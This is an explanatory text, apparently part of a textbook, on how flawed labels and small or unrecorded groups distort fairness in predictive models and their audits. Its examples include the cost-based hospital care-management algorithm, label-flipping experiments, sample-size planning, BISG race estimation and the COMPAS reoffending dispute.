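Training data with no wrong entries can still produce a misleading model if it records something other than what the model is meant to predict. The best-known case concerns a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer,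 Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines its use at a large academic hospital, using the algorithm's inputs and scores and data on what later happened to the patients.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary-care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

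The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as black with 43,539 who identified as white, using records from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. These measurements are useful evidence because they do not depend on which diagnoses a doctor has entered.

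However, the algorithm's cost predictions were close to calibrated for both groups. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that compared predicted with actual cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

The problem was that black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They still cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker. Comparing average costs would therefore have hidden the error, which appears only among patients with similar health.

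Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, and to the relationship between black patients and their doctors. In a trial they cite, black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to other doctors.

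#### How many patients did the label displace?

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared white patients just above the automatic cut-off with black patients just below it. Whenever the black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, continuing until patients near the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the share of black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

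That figure measures how unequal the selection was, but a model trained on a better label could not fully match it, because the simulation picks patients by the conditions they actually had, while a model has to predict them. The researchers therefore trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for their labels, and tested them on a held-out third of the records. The table shows what share of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were black.

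| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for 4.4 percentage points less of all spending and 4.3 points more of all chronic illness. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer looking only at overall performance might have thought the choice of label hardly mattered.

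Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random within each score band, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been chosen. These simulations leave out practical reasons for enrolment, such as where a patient's doctor works, so they are only a rough test of the doctors' judgement.

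The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers conclude that developers can fix this kind of unfairness by changing the label, without a new statistical technique.

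The 84% depends on counting chronic conditions, which are only one measure of health. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, warn that a label can remove a disparity in one measure and leave it in others. They used the synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential hospital records, and built a cost-based score that gave the same result to any two patients who differed only in race. Among patients with equal scores, the racial difference in chronic conditions shrank slightly but did not disappear.

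Then they treated true health as an unobserved quantity that influences several measures, including costs, chronic conditions and blood pressure, and predicted that quantity instead. This reduced the difference much more. The method assumes that, among equally healthy people, the errors in the different measures are unrelated. But people who seldom see a doctor because they have poor access to care may have low costs, few diagnoses and few test results, in which case the method would overestimate their health.

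In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), a podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since his study. Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that health systems are still adopting AI faster than they build the means to detect such disparities. There is also much more research on bias against black patients than on bias against other groups.

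### What is the label supposed to measure?

Social scientists use the term construct for something, such as health need, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply this idea to computer systems that rate people. Their examples include socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk that someone will reoffend. Researchers infer a construct using a measurement model, a set of assumptions about how the construct relates to what they can observe. A developer who uses cost as the label for need is assuming, usually without saying so, that equally sick people cost the same.

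Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to, and construct reliability is how consistently it does so. Random label error mainly reduces reliability, while one-sided error reduces validity. If two billing offices independently calculated a patient's costs and agreed to the dollar, cost would be a highly reliable measure but could still be a poor measure of need.

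One way to test a measure's validity is to check whether it predicts other things that ought to follow from the construct. Cost passes this test, since sicker patients cost more on average. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies a software toolkit, lists cost as a common measure of how much a patient would benefit from care. But the hospital study shows that testing the whole population is not enough, because a measure can follow the construct closely overall while the same value represents different amounts of it in different groups.

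Whether a label is valid also depends on its purpose. An insurer planning next year's budget wants to predict cost itself, so for that purpose the same data contains no label error. Even in the care programme, using cost had some justification, because one of the programme's aims was to save money. People who disagree about the right label may therefore disagree about what the programme is for. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes over what fairness means.

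Hospital readmission, like cost, measures use of care, which depends on insurance, the resources of local hospitals and a patient's willingness to go back, as well as on need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four widely used models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers think such models could underestimate the needs of disadvantaged patients. Black patients in the United States have higher readmission rates than average, but that doesn't rule out an underestimate, just as their higher average costs did not. None of the validation studies the researchers found for these models compared performance for black and white patients.

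#### Tracing how a label comes about

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a measurement model, which connects the recorded label to the target, from a prediction model, which connects the features to the label. Developers often treat the two as one. Testing on held-out records evaluates only the prediction model, because no record contains the true target. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that assume the label and the target are the same.

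The Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, helps separate the two steps. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider which problems would remain. A perfect forecast of cost would still give black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, so the fault in the hospital's algorithm must lie in the label. By contrast, a perfect forecast of default would remove most of the difference in precision that Blattner and Nelson found in credit scores, because that difference came mainly from the limited information in the credit files.

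Guerdan and colleagues also draw a causal diagram of how a label comes about, with arrows running from causes to effects. It includes the features, the facts only a human decision-maker saw, the decision, the target and the recorded label. A label can misrepresent the target in five ways. Measurement error can occur in any task. The other four arise only if the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it. For example, a moderator's decision about whether an online comment is toxic doesn't change the comment, so only measurement error matters.

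Three of those four ways are familiar from bail and lending: selective labels, selection based on recorded or unrecorded facts, and confounding, where unrecorded facts influence both the decision and the outcome. The other is the effect of an intervention. Suppose patients in both groups have a 40% risk of an emergency without help, and a care programme halves it. If 80% of group A's patients and 20% of group B's are in the programme, the records will correctly show emergencies for 24% of group A and 36% of group B. A model trained on these records will rank group A as safer. If the hospital then gives next year's places to the patients with the highest predicted risk, group A will lose the help that kept its rate low.

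Every label in this example accurately records what happened, but the hospital needs to know what would happen without the programme, and the labels can be wrong about that. Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same possible problem because the algorithm they studied influenced who received extra care. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

### Missing people or wrong labels: which does more harm?

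In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues added faults to existing data sets one at a time to measure how much each fault contributes. They used five data sets made up of tables and two made up of medical images, and divided the people in each into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. One data set, Adult, contains the census records that Chen and colleagues also used to predict high incomes. They divided Adult once by sex and once by marital status.

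To simulate thin coverage, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To simulate label error, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. A positive label meant either a desirable outcome, such as a high income or no further offence, or a disease that should get medical attention. The test data kept every group and all the original labels. The models did not receive group membership as a feature.

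The table shows the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten runs. The figures for the five tabular data sets come from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and those for the images come from neural networks. The last column shows the AUC of a separate model trained to predict each person's group from the other features.

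| Data set and disadvantaged group | No change | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped | AUC for guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending), black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
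| Crime rates of communities, by race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin photographs, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, those for women in Adult and women in the chest X-rays. Removing only part of a group had even less effect. With 80% of the women removed, the gap in Adult was 0.09, almost the same as with all of them included. The training data still contained well over a thousand women, which fits the diminishing returns that Rolf and colleagues found. The gap jumped to 0.21 only when no women remained, and it reached 0.30 with a random forest.

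In this data set, flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels raised the gap to 0.21, the same gap as having no women in the training data. Flipping all of them raised it to 0.55. The model then found only 5% of the high-earning women, down from 53%, while the share of high-earning men it found hardly changed, from 61% to 60%.

Wrong labels probably do more harm than missing people because the model learns a false pattern from them. A model trained without any women applies to them what it has learned about men, and much of that is roughly right, since education and occupation help to predict income for both. If the data instead includes women falsely labelled as not having high incomes, the model learns from thousands of examples that people like them do not earn high incomes.

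Removing unmarried people from the training data in Adult even narrowed the gap for them, from 0.36 to 0.29. Only 7% of unmarried people have high incomes, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained only on married people presumably predicts high incomes more often, so it correctly identifies more of the unmarried people who have them. A change in the gap can therefore reflect how readily a model predicts the outcome, as well as how much it has learned about a group.

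The two faults are not quite comparable. Flipping all of a group's positive labels leaves no one in the group recorded as having the outcome, which would be extraordinary in practice. Flipping 20% is more realistic, and in most of the comparisons it widened the gap by 0.08 or less. Flipping labels also directly reduces the quantity that the true positive rate measures. Even so, flipping 20% of the labels produced a larger gap than removing 80% of the group in every comparison except Folktables, where there was no difference. Ceccon and colleagues report similar patterns for other models and for two other measures of fairness.

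#### Why features that reveal the group matter

A model can learn label errors specific to one group only if it can recognise the group. In the hospital example, the model scored group B at three quarters of its true risk, which assumes that the features reveal who belongs to group B. Suppose instead that each combination of features includes equal numbers from both groups, with the same true risk. The model then has to give both groups the same score, 87.5% of the true risk, which is the average of the full risk recorded for group A and the three quarters recorded for group B. With a cut-off of 18%, it flags patients in both groups from a true risk of about 20.6%. The gap between the groups' scores disappears, but the label errors now harm group A as well.

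The data fit this explanation. When the researchers flipped all positive labels, the four largest gaps, from 0.48 to 0.67, occurred in the four comparisons where other features predicted the group with an AUC above 0.9. In Compas and Folktables, where the AUC was below 0.7, the gap did not change significantly.

Eight comparisons are few, and these data sets differ in many other ways, so Ceccon and colleagues also ran a more direct experiment. They removed features from Adult one by one, starting with the one most closely related to sex, and flipped labels again after each step. The less the remaining features revealed about sex, the less the flipped labels widened the gap. In Folktables, where the features revealed less to begin with, the same procedure made a smaller difference.

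However, the gap can shrink even when predictions get worse for the disadvantaged group. In Compas, a true positive is a person whom the model correctly predicted would not reoffend. Flipping all of the black defendants' positive labels reduced the gap from 0.17 to 0.15, but the model's true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. With another type of model, a support vector classifier, both rates fell to zero, so the gap was also zero.

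Removing features that reveal the group can therefore spread the harm of wrong labels without undoing it. Equal opportunity alone cannot detect this form of levelling down, so a developer who removes such features should also check whether the disadvantaged group's true positive rate has improved.

#### What the experiments compare against

Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased, meaning only that they are random samples of the original data. Those data may already contain errors. The chest X-ray labels, for example, come from software that read radiologists' reports. The experiments are good evidence of what happens when more errors enter the training labels, but they cannot show how many errors the original labels contained or whether the model trained without added errors was fair.

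The results on coverage have a similar limit, because the test sets lack anyone the original data missed. Removing many recorded women from the training data often changes little for women like those in the test set. This doesn't show that coverage rarely matters, and Alloula and colleagues found attributes for which it mattered a good deal.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are even slightly wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better for that group. They compared the gap with and without the group after flipping 20% of its positive labels. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons. But in five of those six, the average change was smaller than its standard deviation, which measures how much the result varied from run to run. For the crime rates, for instance, the gap narrowed by 0.11 on average, with a standard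 deviation of 0.17, so it could easily have widened in a single run.

The exception was unmarried people in Adult, where leaving the group out narrowed the gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06. But leaving them out also narrowed it by 0.07 when no labels were flipped, so label error explains only part of the change. For women in Adult, leaving the group out widened the gap by 0.13 with the original labels but made almost no difference (a change of −0.01) when 20% of the labels were wrong. This supports the more modest conclusion that records with wrong labels can lose much of their value for the group they describe.

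The researchers warn against treating their findings as a reason to neglect inclusion. They advise developers to find and compare several possible labels before choosing one, as Obermeyer's team did with cost and chronic conditions. They think developers who have only a few carefully labelled records of a disadvantaged group should use them mainly for testing.

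## How far can an audit be trusted when groups are small or unrecorded?

A few carefully labelled records of a disadvantaged group, which Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to save for testing, can reveal a large gap in errors but not a moderate one. An audit measures a model's errors by group on test data, so its result is an estimate from a sample. The smallest group usually determines its precision. The examples here assume that the test labels are correct.

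### Planning an audit

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, treat an audit as a statistical study that auditors should plan before they collect any data. For a hospital's model of surgical complications, the steps might be:

1. Define the target population, meaning the patients whom the model will score, and the groups to compare.
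2. Choose an error measure that fits the likely harm, such as the true positive rate if the main danger is missing complications.
3. Decide how large a gap to tolerate, for example 5 percentage points. The gap that already exists without the model can serve as a guide.
4. Draw test patients at random from each group, run the model on them and find out who had a complication.
5. Calculate the gap and its 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true gap in 95% of audits.
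6. Compare the interval with the tolerated gap.

The model fails if the whole interval lies above 5 points and passes if it all lies below. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive. In the hospital example from the beginning, the 35-point gap in true positive rates has an interval of about 19 to 51, so it is clearly too large even though group B had only 40 cases. The 10-point gap in false positive rates has an interval from just below 0 to 20, so it could be due to chance.

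Singh and colleagues point out that many published audits report the gap without its interval. They also distinguish between testing whether a model is unfair and testing whether it is fair. An outside auditor usually presumes that the gap is tolerable until the data show otherwise. A developer who wants to show that a model is fair should presume that the gap is too large until the data show otherwise, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to test very few people.

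### How many cases does an audit need?

Only people who have the outcome count towards a true positive rate. If a model catches a share *p* of *n* cases, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Cases in the group | Margin around a true positive rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points |
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. With 10 cases, the formula is only a rough guide. If the model catches 8 of them, the formula gives an upper limit of 105%, while an exact calculation gives a range of 44% to 97%. A test this small cannot distinguish a model that misses half of a group's complications from one that misses almost none.

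If one patient in ten has a complication, 100 cases require about 1,000 patients. For a whole audit, the formula that Singh and colleagues recommend gives the number of people to test as

7.85 × (*v*_A/*s*_A + *v*_B/*s*_B) / (true gap − tolerated gap)²

Here *s* is a group's share of the test sample. For the true positive rate, *v* is *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the share of the group who have the outcome. The value 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance that the audit detects the gap and at most a 5% chance of failing a model whose gap is tolerable.

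Suppose the true positive rate is 90% in group A and 80% in group B, and 10% of patients in each group have complications. To detect any gap, an auditor needs about 13,300 patients when sampling at random from a population that is 10% group B. The most efficient split, with 57% of the sample from group B, needs only about 3,850. If the auditor tolerates a gap of up to 5 points, showing that the true gap is larger takes about 15,400 patients even with that split.

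Demographic parity is easier to check than the true positive rate because auditors do not need to know the outcomes. In an example with income data, Singh and colleagues found that auditing the true positive rate also required data on about 1.6 times as many people.

### Combinations of groups

Groups shrink quickly when auditors combine several attributes. Suppose a hospital tests 10,000 patients, of whom 10% belong to group B, and 10% of every group have complications. Group B has 100 cases, which gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points. The women in group B have about 50 cases and a margin of 11 points. If a fifth of those women are over 75, they have about 10 cases and a margin of 25 points.

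In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025, since revised), Tomar simulated audits on US census records that divide people into nine racial categories and two sexes. On average, 5.8 of the 18 combinations had fewer than 25 people in the test data, and Tomar excluded them because the estimates would have been too unstable. New York City's rules on hiring software similarly let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a percentage cutoff is a poor guide to precision, because 2% of a file of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people, easily enough to measure how often the software selects them.

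An audit can miss large gaps if it excludes combinations of attributes that have few cases, or if it checks each attribute separately. In this example, each of the four combinations has the same number of cases.

| True positive rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Group B | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both groups | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model can miss three times as many complications among women in group A as among men in group A even when separate audits by group and by sex find no gap. Kearns and colleagues named this pattern fairness gerrymandering in 2018. Checking every combination of attributes is rarely possible, because five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations, many with no one in the test data.

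Checking more combinations also produces more false alarms. Suppose a model treats 18 groups exactly alike and an auditor tests each group at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one will show a significant gap. Comparing only the best and worst groups is just as misleading. If every group has 100 cases and a true positive rate of 80%, the highest and lowest of the 18 measured rates will typically differ by about 15 points.

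The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For 18 groups with 100 cases each, this widens the margin from 8 to 12 points, so the auditor raises fewer false alarms but misses more real gaps. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed a method that limits false alarms across many overlapping groups at once. They used it to search COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of the 2016 dispute, for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5% higher than the average defendant's. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among black defendants, too, the excess was concentrated among the young, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

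*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses Bayesian modelling and mathematical limits on sampling error to keep the stated uncertainty valid when a combination has very few members. This prevents auditors from drawing overconfident conclusions, but a valid uncertainty interval for ten cases is still wide.

### When no one recorded the group

Test data often do not record which group each person belongs to. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race on applications for credit cards or car loans, although it requires them to record it for mortgages. Regulators and companies therefore guess applicants' race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address.

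Suppose that, according to the census, 30% of people with a certain surname are black and 70% are white. An applicant with this surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is black is

(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 56%

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. That is doubtful, since relatives often live near each other. US regulators nevertheless relied on BISG in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that still uses BISG to estimate six racial and ethnic categories.

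#### Why the errors can go either way

Random mistakes in guessing people's groups make a gap between the groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each guessed group really belong to the other, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

But mistakes in guessing people's group from their address are not random when the address also affects the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B, and rejects everyone in a poor one, where the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, but an auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds 100% and 0%.

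The auditor could instead use the probabilities as weights, counting each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood. If the lender favoured group A within each neighbourhood, weighting would miss that part of the gap.

The researchers tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants' true race was on record, but the researchers guessed it from neighbourhood alone. Assigning each person to one group overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The overstatement generally grew as the researchers required more certainty before assigning anyone to a group. Raising the required probability from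 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants left out of the audit from 6.5% to 63%.

#### How large are the errors?

For small-business loans, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that racial gaps in approval looked 43% smaller when race was estimated with BISG than when it was estimated from images. The estimated gap was about 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.3, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). The image-based estimates can also have errors, because they are not applicants' own reports of their race.

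Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared guessed race with self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. A version of BISG that also uses first names classified 140,072 of the 433,825 black voters as white.

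Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for black voters than for white voters by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by guessed race. The mixing of groups alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but voters in mostly black areas, where premiums were higher, were presumably more likely to be guessed black. For Hispanic voters, the guesses slightly understated the gap ($3.32 instead of $3.55). Location probably matters more here than in most audits, because premiums in this data set could differ only by ZIP code, age and sex.

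An auditor cannot rely on a standard correction to fix a gap measured using guessed groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that guessed groups generally cannot determine the true gap, however many people the data cover. They instead calculate the range of gaps that the data allow, much as other researchers do when outcomes are missing.

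Getting a single figure requires another assumption. Weighting by BISG probabilities is correct if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics, which is awkward to assume in an audit for discrimination. McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, instead assume that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the same other characteristics. This assumption can hold when a lender discriminates by race, but not when the lender reacts to the surname itself.

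### Would a second audit recommend the same model?

Companies also use audits to choose among versions of a model, and Tomar tested how stable these choices are. The simulated audits covered models that used census records to predict one of four things: whether a person had a high income, had a job, had public health insurance or had recently moved house. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four alternatives. Two added artificial records made by blending real ones, one reweighted the training data, and one used separate thresholds for each group to satisfy equalized odds. One of the five was then recommended under a fixed rule, such as choosing the model with the smallest gap among those that lost no more than one point of accuracy.

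Tomar hid the race and sex labels of some or all people and checked whether the audit's recommendation changed. In seven scenarios, labels were removed at random, leaving between 0% and 80% of them. In three others, people in the largest combination of race and sex were four times as likely to keep their labels as everyone else. The recommendation differed from that of an audit with every label in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons.

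This effect of missing data looks less serious when compared with plain reruns. When Tomar repeated audits with every label present and changed only the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons.

The two figures measure different kinds of variation. Each comparison with hidden labels used the same sampled people in both audits. A rerun used a new sample of people as well as new random choices in training, so its recommendation could change for more reasons. The figures therefore do not show that missing labels matter less than the randomness of the algorithms, but they do show that a recommendation can easily change when someone repeats the whole audit. Many of the changes were between models with nearly equal results. Only 18.1% of the comparisons with hidden labels showed a change in which the recommended model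 led by at least one percentage point in both audits.

Tomar hid the labels only while training and adjusting the models. The simulated auditor still used everyone's true race and sex to measure errors and choose a model, which a real auditor with incomplete records could not do. We therefore cannot learn from the experiment how much missing labels distort the measured gaps.

When the ordinary model was rerun, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between the two runs in 58.4% of pairs. An audit that names the worst-served combination after a single run may therefore name another one next time. Tomar recommends that auditors publish such rerun figures beside their results, along with the number of people whose group is unknown.

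The equalized-odds thresholds differed from the other models by much more than reruns could explain. They reduced the gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points on average, but lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points. Part of that loss arises because the method optimizes balanced accuracy, while the other models optimize ordinary accuracy. But balanced accuracy also fell, by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-served combination, so the smaller gap came largely from levelling down, even though it would have looked like a success in an audit that reported only the gap.

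### Using records without labels

Auditors often have far more records than labels, especially in medicine, where an expert needs 2 to 15 minutes to label an image. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) introduces a method that also uses the unlabelled records. The method first uses the labelled records in each group to estimate how likely the outcome is for people with a given score, flag and other characteristics, such as age. It then fills in that probability for every unlabelled record and calculates the error rates from the filled-in values.

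Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled records from group B, and its model flags 2,000 of them. In a small labelled sample, 40% of flagged patients and 2.5% of the others have the disease. The hospital can then expect 800 cases among the flagged patients and 200 among the rest, which gives a true positive rate of 80%. The 40% and the 2.5% still come from the small labelled sample, but the unlabelled records show almost exactly how many patients the model flags. Unlabelled records can help much more when the model gives detailed scores instead of a simple flag.

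The filled-in values may be wrong. Gao and Gronsbell proved that their estimate still approaches the true gap as the number of labels grows, even if the formula for filling in outcomes is wrong, provided that the formula includes the model's score and flag. An earlier method assumed a particular curve relating scores to outcomes. In a simulation where that curve was wrong, the earlier method's 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the additional labels narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate.

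The researchers tested their own method on a model that detects depression from hospital records, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. It cut the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5% compared with using the labelled patients alone. An auditor using only labelled patients would need about 1.8 times as many to get the same improvement. Neither method found a significant gap. In a second audit, of a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, the method cut the variance of the estimated gap between men and women by 60.9% for true positive rates. For false positive rates the paper reports a cut of 56.3%, but its own efficiency figure of 1.97 implies about 49%. In the X-ray audit, the more precise estimate suggested a gap in true positive rates between the sexes.

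These gains depend on the method's assumption that the labelled records are a random sample of all the records, or of each group. If doctors labelled mainly the patients they were worried about, the selective-labels problem returns. The auditor also has to know everyone's group, so the method does not help when race is missing.

Cutting the variance by 43.5% makes a confidence interval about a quarter narrower, so a margin of 8 points becomes 6. With ten cases, the margin would fall from 25 points to 19, but the method is less reliable with so little data. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the method's intervals missed the true gap more often than they should have, and so did intervals based on the labelled records alone.

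## Can an audit find unfairness if its own test labels are wrong?

More test patients make an audit more precise, but they do not correct systematic errors in the labels. Suppose a hospital's records show a disease in 20% of group A and 15% of group B. The records would look the same whether they are correct and the disease is less common in group B, or 20% of each group have the disease and doctors missed a quarter of group B's cases.

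Adding more features would not help us tell the two worlds apart. Suppose that in the second world, doctors missed a quarter of group B's cases at every combination of features. If the records showed a 30% risk for some of these patients, their true risk would be 30% in the first world and 40% in the second. Any calculation on the records would give the same answer in both worlds, so an audit that treats the records as correct would pass a model that reproduces them in either one.

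The auditor therefore needs either evidence from outside the records or an assumption. A small random sample can be enough evidence. Out of every 1,000 people in group B, the records list 850 as healthy, and in the second world 50 of those are ill. If the hospital reliably re-examined 50 of the 850, chosen at random, it would find at least one missed case about 95% of the time. In the first world it would find none, however many people it examined. An auditor who can't re-examine anyone might instead assume that the disease is equally common in both groups, which implies the second world. If that assumption is false, the auditor will introduce errors into accurate labels.

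### What wrong labels do to measured error rates

In the second world, 200 of 1,000 people in group B have the disease, and the records list 50 of those 200 as healthy. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 160 of the 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 healthy ones.

If the 50 missing cases are a random sample of the 200, the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 120 of the 150 recorded cases, so its measured true positive rate is still 80%. But the auditor counts the 40 as false alarms, along with the 80 real ones, so the measured false positive rate is 120 of 850, or 14.1%. If group A's labels are correct and the model has the same true error rates there, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model violates equalized odds.

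The result changes if the missing cases are not random.

| Which 50 cases the records miss | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct labels) | 80% | 10% |
| A random sample | 80% | 14.1% |
| All 40 that the model misses, and 10 others | 100% | 10.6% |
| Only cases that the model flags | 73% | 15.3% |

A model looks best when it misses the same people as the records do. This is likely, because the model usually learns from records with the same omissions. If doctors overlook the disease in a recognisable type of patient, the model learns to class those patients as healthy, and its mistakes are counted as correct because they match the test labels.

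### Hidden reoffenders and the COMPAS dispute

An auditor who doesn't know which labels are wrong can still calculate how different amounts of label error would affect the results, much as analysts do when outcomes are missing. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this kind of sensitivity analysis to risk scores for defendants. These scores predict arrest, so the paper examines how conclusions about fairness would change if some people reoffended without being arrested.

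To keep the calculation simple, the researchers assumed that nobody was arrested for an offence they hadn't committed and that the records of black defendants were correct. "Hidden reoffenders" are then white defendants who reoffended but were never arrested. This group can also stand for the extra share of white reoffenders whom the police miss, so the second assumption is less drastic than it sounds. The researchers also show how to drop that assumption.

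In the data ProPublica used, COMPAS gave a high-risk rating to 52% of the white defendants who were later rearrested and 23% of those who were not. Both rates were higher for black defendants. Correcting the labels would move defendants who reoffended but were not rearrested from the second group to the first, and the effect on the rates would depend on how COMPAS had scored them.

| Share of hidden reoffenders rated high risk | True gap in true positive rates | True gap in false positive rates |
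|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | Larger than measured | Smaller than measured |
| 23% to 52% | Larger than measured | Larger than measured |
| Above 52% | Smaller than measured | Larger than measured |

No pattern of hidden reoffending makes both gaps smaller than they appear. The gap in true positive rates would be smaller only if COMPAS were better at identifying hidden reoffenders than at identifying those the police caught, which Fogliato and colleagues consider unlikely.

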